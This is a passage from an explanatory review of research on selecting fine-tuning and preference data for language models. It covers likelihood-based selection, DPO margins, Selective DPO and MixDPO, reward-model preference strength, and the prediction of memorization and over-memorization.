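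Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on only the 10% of tokens to which it assigned the highest probability, and its accuracy in mathematics was higher than after standard fine-tuning on every token. The model can't learn much new mathematics from such tokens. The training may have helped by making it apply what it had already learned more consistently, and by disturbing that knowledge less.

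Models seem to need less familiar responses to learn to reason at length. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models write long solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on each set of solutions. Qwen2.5 7B reached 47.6% accuracy when trained on the set with the lowest average loss per token (0.55), 52.0% on a set with a loss of 0.65 and 42.7% on one with a loss of 1.36. These losses correspond to likelihood scores of about 0.58, 0.52 and 0.26, so the best set fell between the most and least likely.

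Yang and colleagues propose a score that uses the rank of each token among all the tokens the model could have chosen. The **rank-surprisal ratio** is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \min(\text{rank}_t,\, 100)}{\sum_t \log(1/p_t)}$$

A low ratio is better. The ratio is low when the model assigns a response's tokens low probabilities but still ranks them near the top. It is 9.5 if every token has a probability of 0.9 and rank 1, 1.7 if every token has a probability of 0.3 and rank 2, and 5.1 if every token has a probability of 0.02 and rank 20.

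The researchers then picked one of 33 candidate solutions to each problem. For Qwen2.5 7B, choosing the most likely solution gave 46.4% accuracy, barely above the 45.7% from a random choice. Choosing the solution with the lowest ratio gave 53.2%. Across five models, the most likely solution beat a random one by at most 3.2 points, and it did slightly worse for one model.

*LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tested GRAPE's rule, with 33 long solutions per problem to choose from, and it did worse than random selection for all three models. When trained on one solution per problem, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 13.2% with the likeliest solution and 21.0% with a random one. Most of this gap comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the scores were 14.3% and 40.4%. Qwen2.5 1.5B did better with the likeliest solutions than with random ones on all three mathematics tests,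 but worse on GPQA. The rule therefore seems to have done more harm on questions outside the training data's subject than on those within it.

The solutions that worked best in this test had low probability under the models. Yu and colleagues select solutions by estimating how fast the training loss would fall, and this gave the highest average accuracy for every model. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B assigned the tokens of the chosen solutions an average probability of 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the whole pool.

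The size and content of the response pool may explain why GRAPE succeeded on the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 data but not here. The pool for that data had about three responses per instruction, so the most likely one was rarely extreme, and many instructions asked for ordinary answers that the models could nearly write already. With 33 long solutions from 11 strong models, the most likely solution is often the one closest to how the smaller model already reasons, which is what the training is supposed to change.

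## Preference pairs: training on clear and on close comparisons

Fine-tuning on one chosen response per prompt doesn't use the responses that the developer rejects. Preference training does, by pushing the model toward the better response in each preference pair and away from the worse one. In some pairs the better response is obvious, for example when a correct answer is paired with nonsense. In others, people would disagree about which response is better. A developer can again train on the easy examples, the hard ones or a mixture.

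Many of the experiments use UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different language models. GPT-4 rated the responses, and two of the four form each prompt's preference pair.

### The DPO loss and its margin

DPO begins with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and keeps a frozen copy of it for comparison. Let $p_\theta$ be the probabilities from the model in training and $p_0$ those from the frozen starting model. The loss on a pair is

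$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(M), \qquad M = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\sigma(M) = 1/(1+e^{-M})$, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Regrouping the terms shows what the margin $M$ measures:

$$M = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_0(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

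The first term is the model's current gap in log-probability between the two responses, and the second is the gap before training. The DPO margin is therefore $\beta$ times the amount the gap has widened.

Suppose the starting model gives the two responses log-probabilities of −20 and −22, as in the earlier example, and training changes them to −21 and −27. The gap has widened by 4, from 2 to 6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.4 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. But the better response is now less probable by a factor of about 2.7. The DPO loss falls as the gap widens even if both responses become less likely, a side effect that researchers call likelihood displacement.

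At the first step of DPO, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however clear or close the comparison is. A frozen model can sort single responses by likelihood, but it needs some training before it can sort pairs by DPO loss.

The gradient contains the same kind of factor as in classifiers, $1 - \sigma(M)$, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.12 once the margin $M$ reaches 2. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives this factor for a simplified, linear version of DPO, in which each pair's influence shrinks as its margin grows.

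### Three kinds of gap

Researchers use "margin" for at least three quantities, and a pair can be clear by one of them and close by another:

| Gap | Source | Example for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability gap, or its change during training | The model that the developer is training | −20 against −22, a gap of 2 |
| Reward gap | A reward model, trained separately to score responses | 1.3 against 1.6, a gap of −0.3 |
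| Rating gap | People, or an AI judge such as GPT-4 | 8 against 7 out of 10, a gap of 1 |

In this invented example, the judge and the policy (the model in training) favour the first response, while the reward model favours the second. They also measure the gap between responses in different units, so a gap of 1 can't be interpreted without knowing which of them produced it.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, combine the log-probability gap and the rating gap in one loss. They use datasets in which people recorded how strongly they preferred the better response, as a whole number $k$. Their main method replaces $M$ in the DPO loss with

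$$\frac{M - \tau k}{q(x)}$$

With the constant $\tau$, the loss requires a wider log-probability gap where people had a stronger preference. The scale $q(x)$, which a small network predicts for each prompt, makes the loss less sensitive on some prompts than on others. Khorasani and colleagues fit this network to held-out margins from five models, each trained on four fifths of the prompts.

The method also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens, which deals with the length problem. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with a stronger model's, the full method reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. Length control corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The method changes three things at once, so the gain can't be credited to the strength labels alone.

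### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues define difficulty by the first kind of gap, the policy's own. Their **learned step** is the earliest training step after which a pair's margin stays above 0.4:

$$\text{LS} = \min\{\,t : M_{t'} > 0.4 \ \text{ for all } t' > t\,\}$$

They compute it only on pairs outside the training data. With their $\beta$ of 0.01, a margin of 0.4 means the log-probability gap has widened by 40. This happens, for example, if each token of a 200-token worse response becomes about 18% less probable while the better response's probability stays the same. A 20-token response would need ten times the change in log-probability per token, so in principle this measure makes short pairs look harder. In the data, the hard pairs had, if anything, longer responses.

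To check that the learned step depends on the pair and not on the particular training run, Gao and colleagues tracked 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs through 40 runs. They used four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and trained each on ten different samples of the data. Pairs learned late in one run were mostly learned late in the others too.

Finding the learned step requires a measurement after every update, which takes too much compute for a whole dataset. A substitute that takes less compute is **validation loss**, the DPO loss on a held-out pair at the end of training. The six half-data models from the first section give three such scores per pair. The rank correlation between average learned step and average validation loss was between 0.92 and 0.93 for the four models. Both measures come from the same margin, so their agreement shows that validation loss can replace the learned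 step, but it isn't independent evidence that either measures difficulty.

Selective DPO then trains on the pairs with the lowest validation loss, from easy to hard. These are the results on UltraFeedback, where the method kept the easiest half. Win rates are percentages against a GPT-4 model:

| Test | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
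| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

Dropping the hard half raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 16 points for Mistral 7B and by nearly 10 for Llama 3 8B. With length control the gains were 12 and 7 points, so some of the improvement came from longer answers, a tendency Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The lead over the best rival loss function was smaller, at 5 and 3 points before length control. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off from earlier runs that they had tested on the same 805 questions with a different judge, which probably inflates the result a little.

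Which pairs were included mattered much more than their order. In runs on four models and two datasets, shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them. Performance fell when training continued on to the hard pairs.

Dropping the hard half of the pairs also lowered Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K mathematics problems. The model scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the low score to two things: mathematics problems are often among the hard pairs that the method discards, and the model often wrote correct answers in a conversational style that the automatic grader rejected. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models lost little or nothing compared with their scores before preference training.

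### Mislabelled pairs or difficult ones

A pair can have a high validation loss because its label is wrong. Gao and colleagues argue that this is mostly not the reason, and that hard pairs exceed what the model is able to learn. They tested three rival explanations by training Mistral 7B on a smaller, carefully made dataset of 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla:

- If the labels were wrong, flipping them should help. Flipping the hardest 40% did not stop the drop in performance.
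- If the model was forgetting the easy pairs as it moved on to a different kind of data, mixing random pairs into every batch should help. It made no difference.
- If the learning rate was wrong, changing it should remove or delay the drop. Neither a higher nor a lower rate did.

The flipping test rules out only the possibility that most of the hardest pairs have wrong labels. If 30% of them did, flipping every label would correct those and make the other 70% wrong. A more targeted version, in which a reward model decided which labels to flip, raised the win rate on UltraFeedback by less than a point for both models.

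Gao and colleagues also print three pairs from each part of the Argilla ranking. In the three easiest, the worse response is in the voice of a giggling child, so the model can identify the better response from style alone. The three from the middle ask for the sum of two long numbers, a judgement about what a sentence implies, and a translation from Japanese to Filipino. Two of the three hardest look mislabelled. In one of these, the prompt asks for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The response labelled better adds a long paragraph about the scenery, while the one labelled worse just punctuates the line. Nine pairs are too few to prove much, but the hardest region seems to contain both labelling errors and difficult tasks, as it did in the classifier datasets.

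The evidence for a limit on what a model can learn comes from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. Gao and colleagues sorted the Argilla pairs from easy to hard, measured the win rate as training moved through them, and fitted a parabola to the results from ten runs. The parabola peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. The larger models benefited from harder pairs, but they may also be better at resisting wrong labels, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. Difficulty partly transferred between sizes, as a ranking from the 3-billion model helped the 7-billion one, though slightly less than its own ranking did.

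### Keeping the close pairs

Discarding half of a dataset that people or an expensive model have rated is wasteful if the discarded pairs are still useful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) argues that the close pairs are good data for a different loss. It defines a pair's difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings, which requires no extra scoring because the ratings already exist. About half of the UltraFeedback pairs have a gap below 1.

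The first experiment by Pang and colleagues agrees with the findings of Gao and colleagues. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with ordinary DPO. The win rate fell as the rating gap narrowed. With close pairs, the loss also fell more slowly and the model separated the two responses less. They suggest that likelihood displacement is the cause. If two responses are nearly identical, lowering the probability of the worse one also lowers the probability of much of the better one.

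MixDPO therefore uses DPO only on the pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, starting with the widest gaps. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the better responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the data, and ignores the worse ones. These are the results on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Arena-Hard figures count a tie as half a win.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
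|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 32.1 | 5.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 26.3 | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1 | 4.7 | 15.0 | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 3.9 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 4.98 |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7 | 6.7 | 20.5 | 5.55 |

MixDPO did best on both AlpacaEval measures and on MT-Bench, but with Llama 3 8B it scored about 5 points below plain DPO on Arena-Hard. Selective DPO's raw win rate with Llama 3 8B was nearly double DPO's, but its advantage disappeared once the score was corrected for length. This makes it more likely that longer answers explain part of Selective DPO's success. The two papers use different judges, so their absolute numbers aren't comparable.

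Switching pairs to supervised fine-tuning helps only when few pairs are switched. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, so that 18,653 pairs got supervised fine-tuning, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 6.5%, below plain DPO. At a threshold of 1.5, which switched about half of the data, the win rate was 3.8%, the same as before preference training. Supervised fine-tuning on the better response from every pair gave 0.3%. Many of these responses are only the better of two mediocre ones, so training the model to imitate large numbers of them makes it worse.

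The choice of pairs also seems to matter. In a test of robustness to noisy ratings, Pang and colleagues swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth, so the closest got DPO and the next closest got supervised fine-tuning. The length-controlled win rate fell to 8.7%. The swap changed the treatment of both groups at once, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from fine-tuning on the closest pairs or from excluding them from DPO. Fine-tuning on a random 12% would have been a useful comparison.

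Pairs with equal ratings are the extreme case of a close comparison. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that the two responses had the same score in about 17% of the UltraFeedback pairs they examined. DPO still treats one of them as the winner. Pang and colleagues trained models on 2,000 such ties, once with highly rated responses and once with poorly rated ones. All four models had length-controlled win rates between 2.7% and 4.2%, so the quality of the responses hardly mattered in tied pairs.

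Nath and colleagues propose a loss that gives more weight to pairs the model can't yet separate and also trains the model to reproduce a reward model's score gaps. They trained on summaries of Reddit posts, using one set of pairs with confident human labels and very different wording, and another with less confident labels and more similar wording. On news articles, the new method beat DPO in 79% of comparisons after training on the clear pairs and 80% after training on the close ones. Because the lead was nearly the same for both sets, it probably comes from something other than the handling of close pairs.

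*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* and Selective DPO both find that close pairs do harm under DPO, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises earlier selection methods for treating quality as a property of the data alone, when it also depends on the model, the training settings and the loss. The close pairs in UltraFeedback are an example of this dependence. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains first on wide-gap pairs that compare the best reasoning strategy for a problem with the alternatives. It then favours pairs with a gap below 0.15 that follow the same strategy and differ only in how well they carry it out.

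### Whether the gaps agree

Gao and colleagues rank pairs by validation loss, while Pang and colleagues rank them by rating gap, so their "hard" groups may contain different pairs. Gao and colleagues compared reward gaps and GPT-4 rating gaps across their three difficulty levels. Hard pairs had somewhat more negative reward gaps, but the distributions overlapped so much that neither gap could predict a pair's level.

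Pang and colleagues report that the rating gap has a clear positive correlation with both the reward gap and the validation loss. The correlation with the reward gap is expected. The correlation with the loss, taken literally, means that pairs with wide rating gaps are harder for the model. This contradicts their own argument, so they may have plotted the loss with its sign reversed. When they ran MixDPO with the reward gap in place of the rating gap, the length-controlled win rate for Llama 3 8B fell from 14.4% to 7.1%, which is worse than plain DPO. They attribute this to the quality of the reward model.

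### Close pairs with correct labels

Close pairs of computer programs can be labeled without doubt, because tests show whether a program works. Cai and colleagues used programs to compare sources of the worse response. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on working programs written by GPT-4o. Then they ran DPO on 24,248 other problems, with a working GPT-4o program as the better response and a program that failed at least one test as the worse one.

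Failed programs from smaller, untrained models worked better than the model's own failures in all 18 combinations of model and source, even though the model's own mistakes are the ones it needs to stop making. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the share of generated programs that passed the tests from 59.7% to 63.3%.

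Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A nearly correct program might return the larger of zero and the list's largest number, which is wrong only when every number is negative. This program shares most of its steps with the correct one, so training the model against it also discourages those correct steps. A program that returns the smallest number gets the main part of the task wrong, so it gives a clearer contrast.

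Cai and colleagues also selected the failed programs by likelihood. For each problem, they drew several from the same source and ranked them by average token log-probability under the starting model. Choosing less likely programs gave better results than choosing likelier ones for every source. With failures from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shares were 63.1% for less likely programs and 61.9% for likelier ones. Low likelihood was therefore an advantage for the worse response in a pair, whereas the GRAPE experiments found that high likelihood was better for responses a model should imitate.

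Part of the benefit did not depend on the particular problem. Failed programs still helped more than random text of the same length after the researchers moved them to other problems and shuffled their tokens. The model seems to learn something general from the contrast between good and bad code, and that contrast is smaller in a close pair.

A wider rating gap isn't always better, because it leaves fewer pairs. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) raised the minimum gap from 1 to 5 points, which cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The average rating of the better responses stayed near 6, while that of the worse ones dropped from 3.7 to 0.9. A strict threshold therefore selects pairs whose worse response is very poor, but whose better response is no better than before. Since the number of training steps changed along with the threshold, the experiment can't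 isolate how useful each kind of pair is.

### Preference strength in reward models

A reward model learns from the same pairs but produces a score $r(x, y)$ for each response instead of writing one. Its loss has the same form as DPO's, with the score gap as the margin:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\right)$$

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used this gap to measure how strong each preference is. They trained ten reward models on all of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between an AI assistant's replies, each with the pairs in a different order. They defined a pair's **preference strength** as its average score gap over the ten models. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength, so the models gave a higher average score to the response marked as worse, even though they had been trained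 on those labels.

On held-out pairs, strength predicted well whether GPT-4 would agree with the human label. It agreed on 16% of the 500 weakest pairs, 54% of the 500 pairs with strength near zero and 96% of the 500 strongest.

Wang and colleagues then sorted the training pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. Performance on held-out pairs followed the ranking most of the way:

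| Position in the ranking | Preference strength | Accuracy of a model trained on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest 20% | Below zero | Worse than guessing |
| Next 20% | Around zero | About 50%, the same as guessing |
| Upper 60% | Above zero | Much better than guessing, but not best for the strongest 10% |

Flipping the labels of the weakest 20% of pairs made those pairs useful for training, which confirms that many of the labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues got no benefit from flipping, but they flipped twice as large a share of a dataset with much cleaner labels, so the two results don't conflict.

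Training on the strongest 10% of pairs led to overfitting, as defined in the first section. The training loss quickly fell to zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simple surface patterns that distinguish the two responses. In one strong pair, the prompt asks for a singer's home address, and one response refuses while the other gives the address. A model could get this pair right by preferring any reply that begins with "No", without learning anything about privacy. Replacing the hard label with a softer target, so that the model isn't trained toward complete certainty, kept the loss from reaching zero and improved accuracy on held-out pairs.

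Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, adapted the confidence-and-variability map to preference pairs. They followed each HH-RLHF pair's reward-model loss over several epochs and computed its mean and variance. The half with the lowest mean loss they called robust, the half with the highest mean loss non-robust, and the half with the highest variance ambiguous. The ambiguous half overlaps with the other two. They trained a reward model on each half, and then used each reward model to train a language model with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that score well. GPT-4 compared the language models' answers with reference answers from the earlier fine-tuning stage:

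| Reward model's training pairs | Helpfulness: wins | Helpfulness: losses | Harmlessness: wins | Harmlessness: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7% | 21.6% | 64.3% | 17.7% |
| All pairs | 32.0% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 20.7% |
| Non-robust half | 20.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 20.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3% | 47.4% | 23.3% | 18.0% |

The robust half beat the full dataset on both tests. The ambiguous half did badly, whereas in the original cartography experiments the ambiguous third outperformed the other two. Noisy labels explain some of this. In one of the non-robust pairs that Zhang and colleagues print, the response labelled better gives advice on stealing a neighbour's jewellery.

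The cartography experiments also defined "ambiguous" differently, using the standard deviation of the probability, while Zhang and colleagues use the variance of the loss, which has no upper limit. Suppose the probability of the choice labelled correct goes from 0.50 to 0.99 for one pair and from 0.50 to 0.01 for another. The standard deviation of the probability is about 0.25 for both pairs, but the standard deviation of the loss is 0.34 for the first and 1.96 for the second. Ranking by loss variance therefore favours pairs where the model comes to prefer the other choice, and these pairs are more likely to have wrong labels.

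If a model has learned from wrong labels and then chooses its training pairs by loss, it will keep the pairs that agree with its mistakes. Held-out scoring tries to solve the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 40% of the labels flipped. A model that trained on all its pairs, from easy to hard, scored 71.5% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. When it also discarded the pairs on which its own loss was highest, the score fell to 67.6%. When two models trained side by side and each chose the low-loss pairs for the other, the score was 74.4%.

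## Measurements during training: memorization and overfitting

Reward models trained only on the strongest preference pairs can overfit by learning surface patterns. A language model trained on single responses can also lower its loss without learning anything that generalizes. When the score of a hard example rises during fine-tuning, the model may have learned a general rule or memorized that one response.

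Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on medical answers, three of which have a likelihood score of 0.20 at the start. The first applies a rule for dosing by body weight that many other answers in the dataset also use. The second gives a patient's reference number. The third states a wrong dose. After several epochs, all three score 0.90. The developer then fine-tunes a second copy of the model on the same data without these three answers, and scores them again:

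| Response | Score before fine-tuning | Score after training on it | Score after training without it | Held-out loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing rule | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.61 → 0.29 |
| Reference number | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.61 → 1.61 |
| Wrong dose | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.61 → 3.00 |

The dosing rule, the reference number and the wrong dose have identical training scores but different held-out losses. The held-out loss falls for the dosing rule because the model can learn the same rule from the other answers, stays level for the reference number because nothing else in the data predicts it, and rises for the wrong dose because the other answers contradict it. By the Bayes identity behind RHO-Loss, the dosing rule should in turn help the model predict the other answers.

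An ordinary validation set gives only an average over the whole dataset, so it can't show which responses the model memorized. Measuring memorization of each example takes many training runs. The six half-data models that Gao and colleagues trained would give a rough estimate, since three of them trained on each example and three did not. Predicting memorization from the model before fine-tuning would take much less compute.

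### Predicting memorization from the base model

Borkar and colleagues tested whether this is possible for word-for-word memorization. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch on a million sequences of 128 tokens, then used the 50-token copying test from the first section to find which sequences it had memorized. The main experiments used Pythia 1.4B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on six kinds of text.

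They computed six features of each sequence from the base model or from the text alone:

- how well a standard compression program, zlib, can shrink the text
- the sequence's perplexity, and the variance of the loss across its tokens
- the norm of the gradient that the sequence produces
- the fall in the sequence's loss after one gradient step on that sequence alone, both in absolute terms and relative to the starting loss

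The researchers then trained a classifier built from decision trees on the results of one fine-tuning run, to learn which combinations of features go with memorization. The table shows its **AUC** for Pythia, after the researchers removed near-duplicates from the classifier's data. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random memorized sequence above a random non-memorized one, so guessing gives 0.5.

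| Text | Share memorized | Compressibility only | Perplexity and loss variance | Gradient features | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% | 0.615 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Books | 0.053% | 0.603 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.31% | 0.738 | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.983 |
| Computer code | 2.56% | 0.633 | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.09% | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
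| Company emails | 4.59% | 0.657 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

On average, the memorized sequences compressed better, had lower perplexity and more even losses across tokens, and showed a larger relative fall in loss after one step. The model therefore mostly memorized the sequences that rank as easy by likelihood. This makes sense because the test requires an exact match. A model that ranks the right token first 90% of the time gets 50 in a row right about 0.5% of the time, while at 99% it does so about 60% of the time. The model has to improve much more on a hard sequence to reproduce it exactly, and one epoch may not be enough.

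Perplexity alone can identify much of the memorized text. With Pythia, the 1% of book passages with the lowest perplexity contained 96% of the memorized ones, compared with 98% for the classifier's top 1%. The classifier's advantage was largest on mathematical web pages, where it identified 74% of the memorized passages and perplexity identified 39%. On conversations, both identified only about 7%.

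Some memorized sequences started with a loss below 0.1, which corresponds to a likelihood score above 0.9. In four of the six kinds of text, a larger group (39% to 78%) started with a higher loss, but the model learned them unusually fast. Their loss fell further after one step than that of three quarters of the sequences with a similar starting loss.

Borkar and colleagues traced these differences to repeated text. Pythia's pretraining data is public, so they could count how often each sequence's eight-token phrases occur in it. For code, the median count was about 97,500 for sequences with a low starting loss, 637 for those the model learned quickly and 114 for those it learned slowly. Repetition within the fine-tuning data was associated with memorization. Among quickly learned mathematical pages with similar starting losses and loss drops, the median count of phrases that appeared elsewhere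 in the fine-tuning data was about 4,700 for memorized pages and 35 for the others. Many examples in the paper are cookie notices, blocks of standard code or a test-preparation site's greeting.

A classifier trained on one kind of text also worked on others. For Pythia, its AUC on a new kind of text was between 0.907 and 0.998, except on conversations, where it was between 0.765 and 0.849. Moving to a different model family lowered the average AUC from 0.964 to 0.924.

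The classifier also transferred between model sizes, better from large to small than from small to large. A classifier trained on Qwen2.5 0.5B had an AUC of 0.965 on web pages but 0.734 on conversations when predicting what the 14B version memorized. One trained on the 14B version had AUCs of 0.999 and 0.827 when predicting what the 0.5B version memorized. The 14B model memorized 93% to 95% of the sequences that the 0.5B model did, and many others. According to fits across five model sizes, a model ten times larger memorizes about 2.5 times as many conversations and 6.8 times as many web pages.

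These results are correlations, so Borkar and colleagues also changed the data. They removed the sequences that the classifier ranked highest and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B again. The table shows the percentage of sequences it memorized:

| Text | All data | Random 10% removed | Top 1% removed | Top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.04 | 1.87 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
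| Web pages | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| Books | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Conversations | 4.87 | 4.54 | 4.32 | 2.90 |

Removing the top 10% hardly affected the model's usefulness. Perplexity on new text of the same kind rose by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 points. Most of these results come from single runs, but three repeats on code gave almost the same reduction.

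Removing the top 10% reduced code memorization less than expected. In a separate run, the top 10% contained 86% of the memorized code, so removing it should have left a rate of about 0.6%, but the measured rate was 1.87%. The model may have memorized other sequences in place of the removed ones.

The study measures exact copying of running text. It doesn't cover responses to prompts or harm to the model's other abilities. Still, its results suggest that if only the likeliest examples are kept, a larger share of the subset may be text that the model will reproduce. This is a problem if the text is private, but less so if it is boilerplate such as a cookie notice.

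### Over-memorization in reasoning tasks

Long training can make a model worse in ways that its test accuracy doesn't show. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 synthetic mathematics problems derived from GSM8K and MATH. Between epochs 3 and 10, the model's accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 75.6% to 76.4%, while its perplexity on the test set's reference solutions grew to about 4.5 times its earlier value. The researchers call this **over-memorization**.

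The mismatch was even larger on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Between epochs 2 and 10, the perplexity of the reference solutions rose from 4.5 to 40.5, while accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.0%. The same pattern appeared in code generation and open-ended instruction following.

Several training choices made it worse:

- **A higher learning rate** brought it on sooner, but a rate ten times lower only delayed it. After 20 epochs at the lower rate, test perplexity reached about 16 with accuracy still above 70%.
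- **Training more parameters** raised perplexity further. When the researchers trained the whole model instead of using LoRA, test perplexity began to climb at around epoch 3.
- **A larger model** started with lower test perplexity but reached higher values later, in a comparison of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

Changing the size of the training set from 5,000 to 100,000 examples did not prevent the problem.

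Ruan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training loss, which raises the probability of the one token in the dataset and lowers that of every alternative, including valid ones. Suppose a problem can be solved by working out either the price or the quantity first, and the model gives each opening a probability of 0.5. After long training, it might give 0.99 to the order most common in its training data and 0.01 to the other. If the test set's reference solution uses the other order, the probability of its opening has fallen fiftyfold, although the model still reaches the right answer. The image classifier that Soudry and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs behaved similarly, with validation loss rising while validation error fell.

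Held-out loss is therefore an imperfect test of whether a model has learned a general rule. On tasks with many valid responses, it can rise because the model has become too committed to one way of answering. But ignoring the rise is also a mistake, because the epoch-10 model was worse in several other ways:

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K accuracy with a neutral opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
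| Average accuracy on six other mathematics tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| AUC of an attack that identifies training examples by their loss | 0.585 | 0.722 |

**Calibration error** is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence and averaged across the groups. Confidence here is the average token probability of the model's own answer. It exceeded 0.9 for most of the epoch-10 model's answers. That model also wrote less varied solutions, so it gained less from sampling several answers to a question and picking the best.

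The losses in accuracy are small. Nearly half of the drop on the six other tests comes from one set of multiple-choice science questions, and the model improved on another test. The increase in the attack's success is clearer. After epoch 10, it was much easier for the attacker to guess whether an example was in the training data.

The simplest remedy Ruan and colleagues recommend is to train for one to four epochs. They also suggest choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those with acceptable validation perplexity. Choosing by perplexity alone gave mixed results. With LoRA, this meant epoch 2, which scored 1.3 points lower on GSM8K and MATH than the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, but 2.7 points higher on the other tests. With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, the checkpoint chosen this way scored 3 points lower on GSM8K and MATH and no higher on the other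 tests.

Averaging the weight changes from epochs 3 and 10 needs no further training, and it raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.5% and the average on the other tests to 61.4%. Another remedy changes the loss so that tokens the model already expects count for less:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-p_t)\,\log\frac{1}{p_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. If training treats the weight $1-p_t$ as a constant, the gradient on the token's logit is $(1-p_t)^2$ instead of $1-p_t$. For a token with $p_t = 0.99$, this is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, so training barely raises its probability further. With this loss, perplexity at epoch 10 was less than half that of ordinary training, and accuracy on the other tests was 60.9% instead of 58.1%. Combining this loss with averaging gave 62.5%.

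This is the opposite of token masking, which drops the tokens the model doesn't expect. The result doesn't show which examples a developer should keep, because Ruan and colleagues varied the training, not the data selection.

### Facts the model did not know

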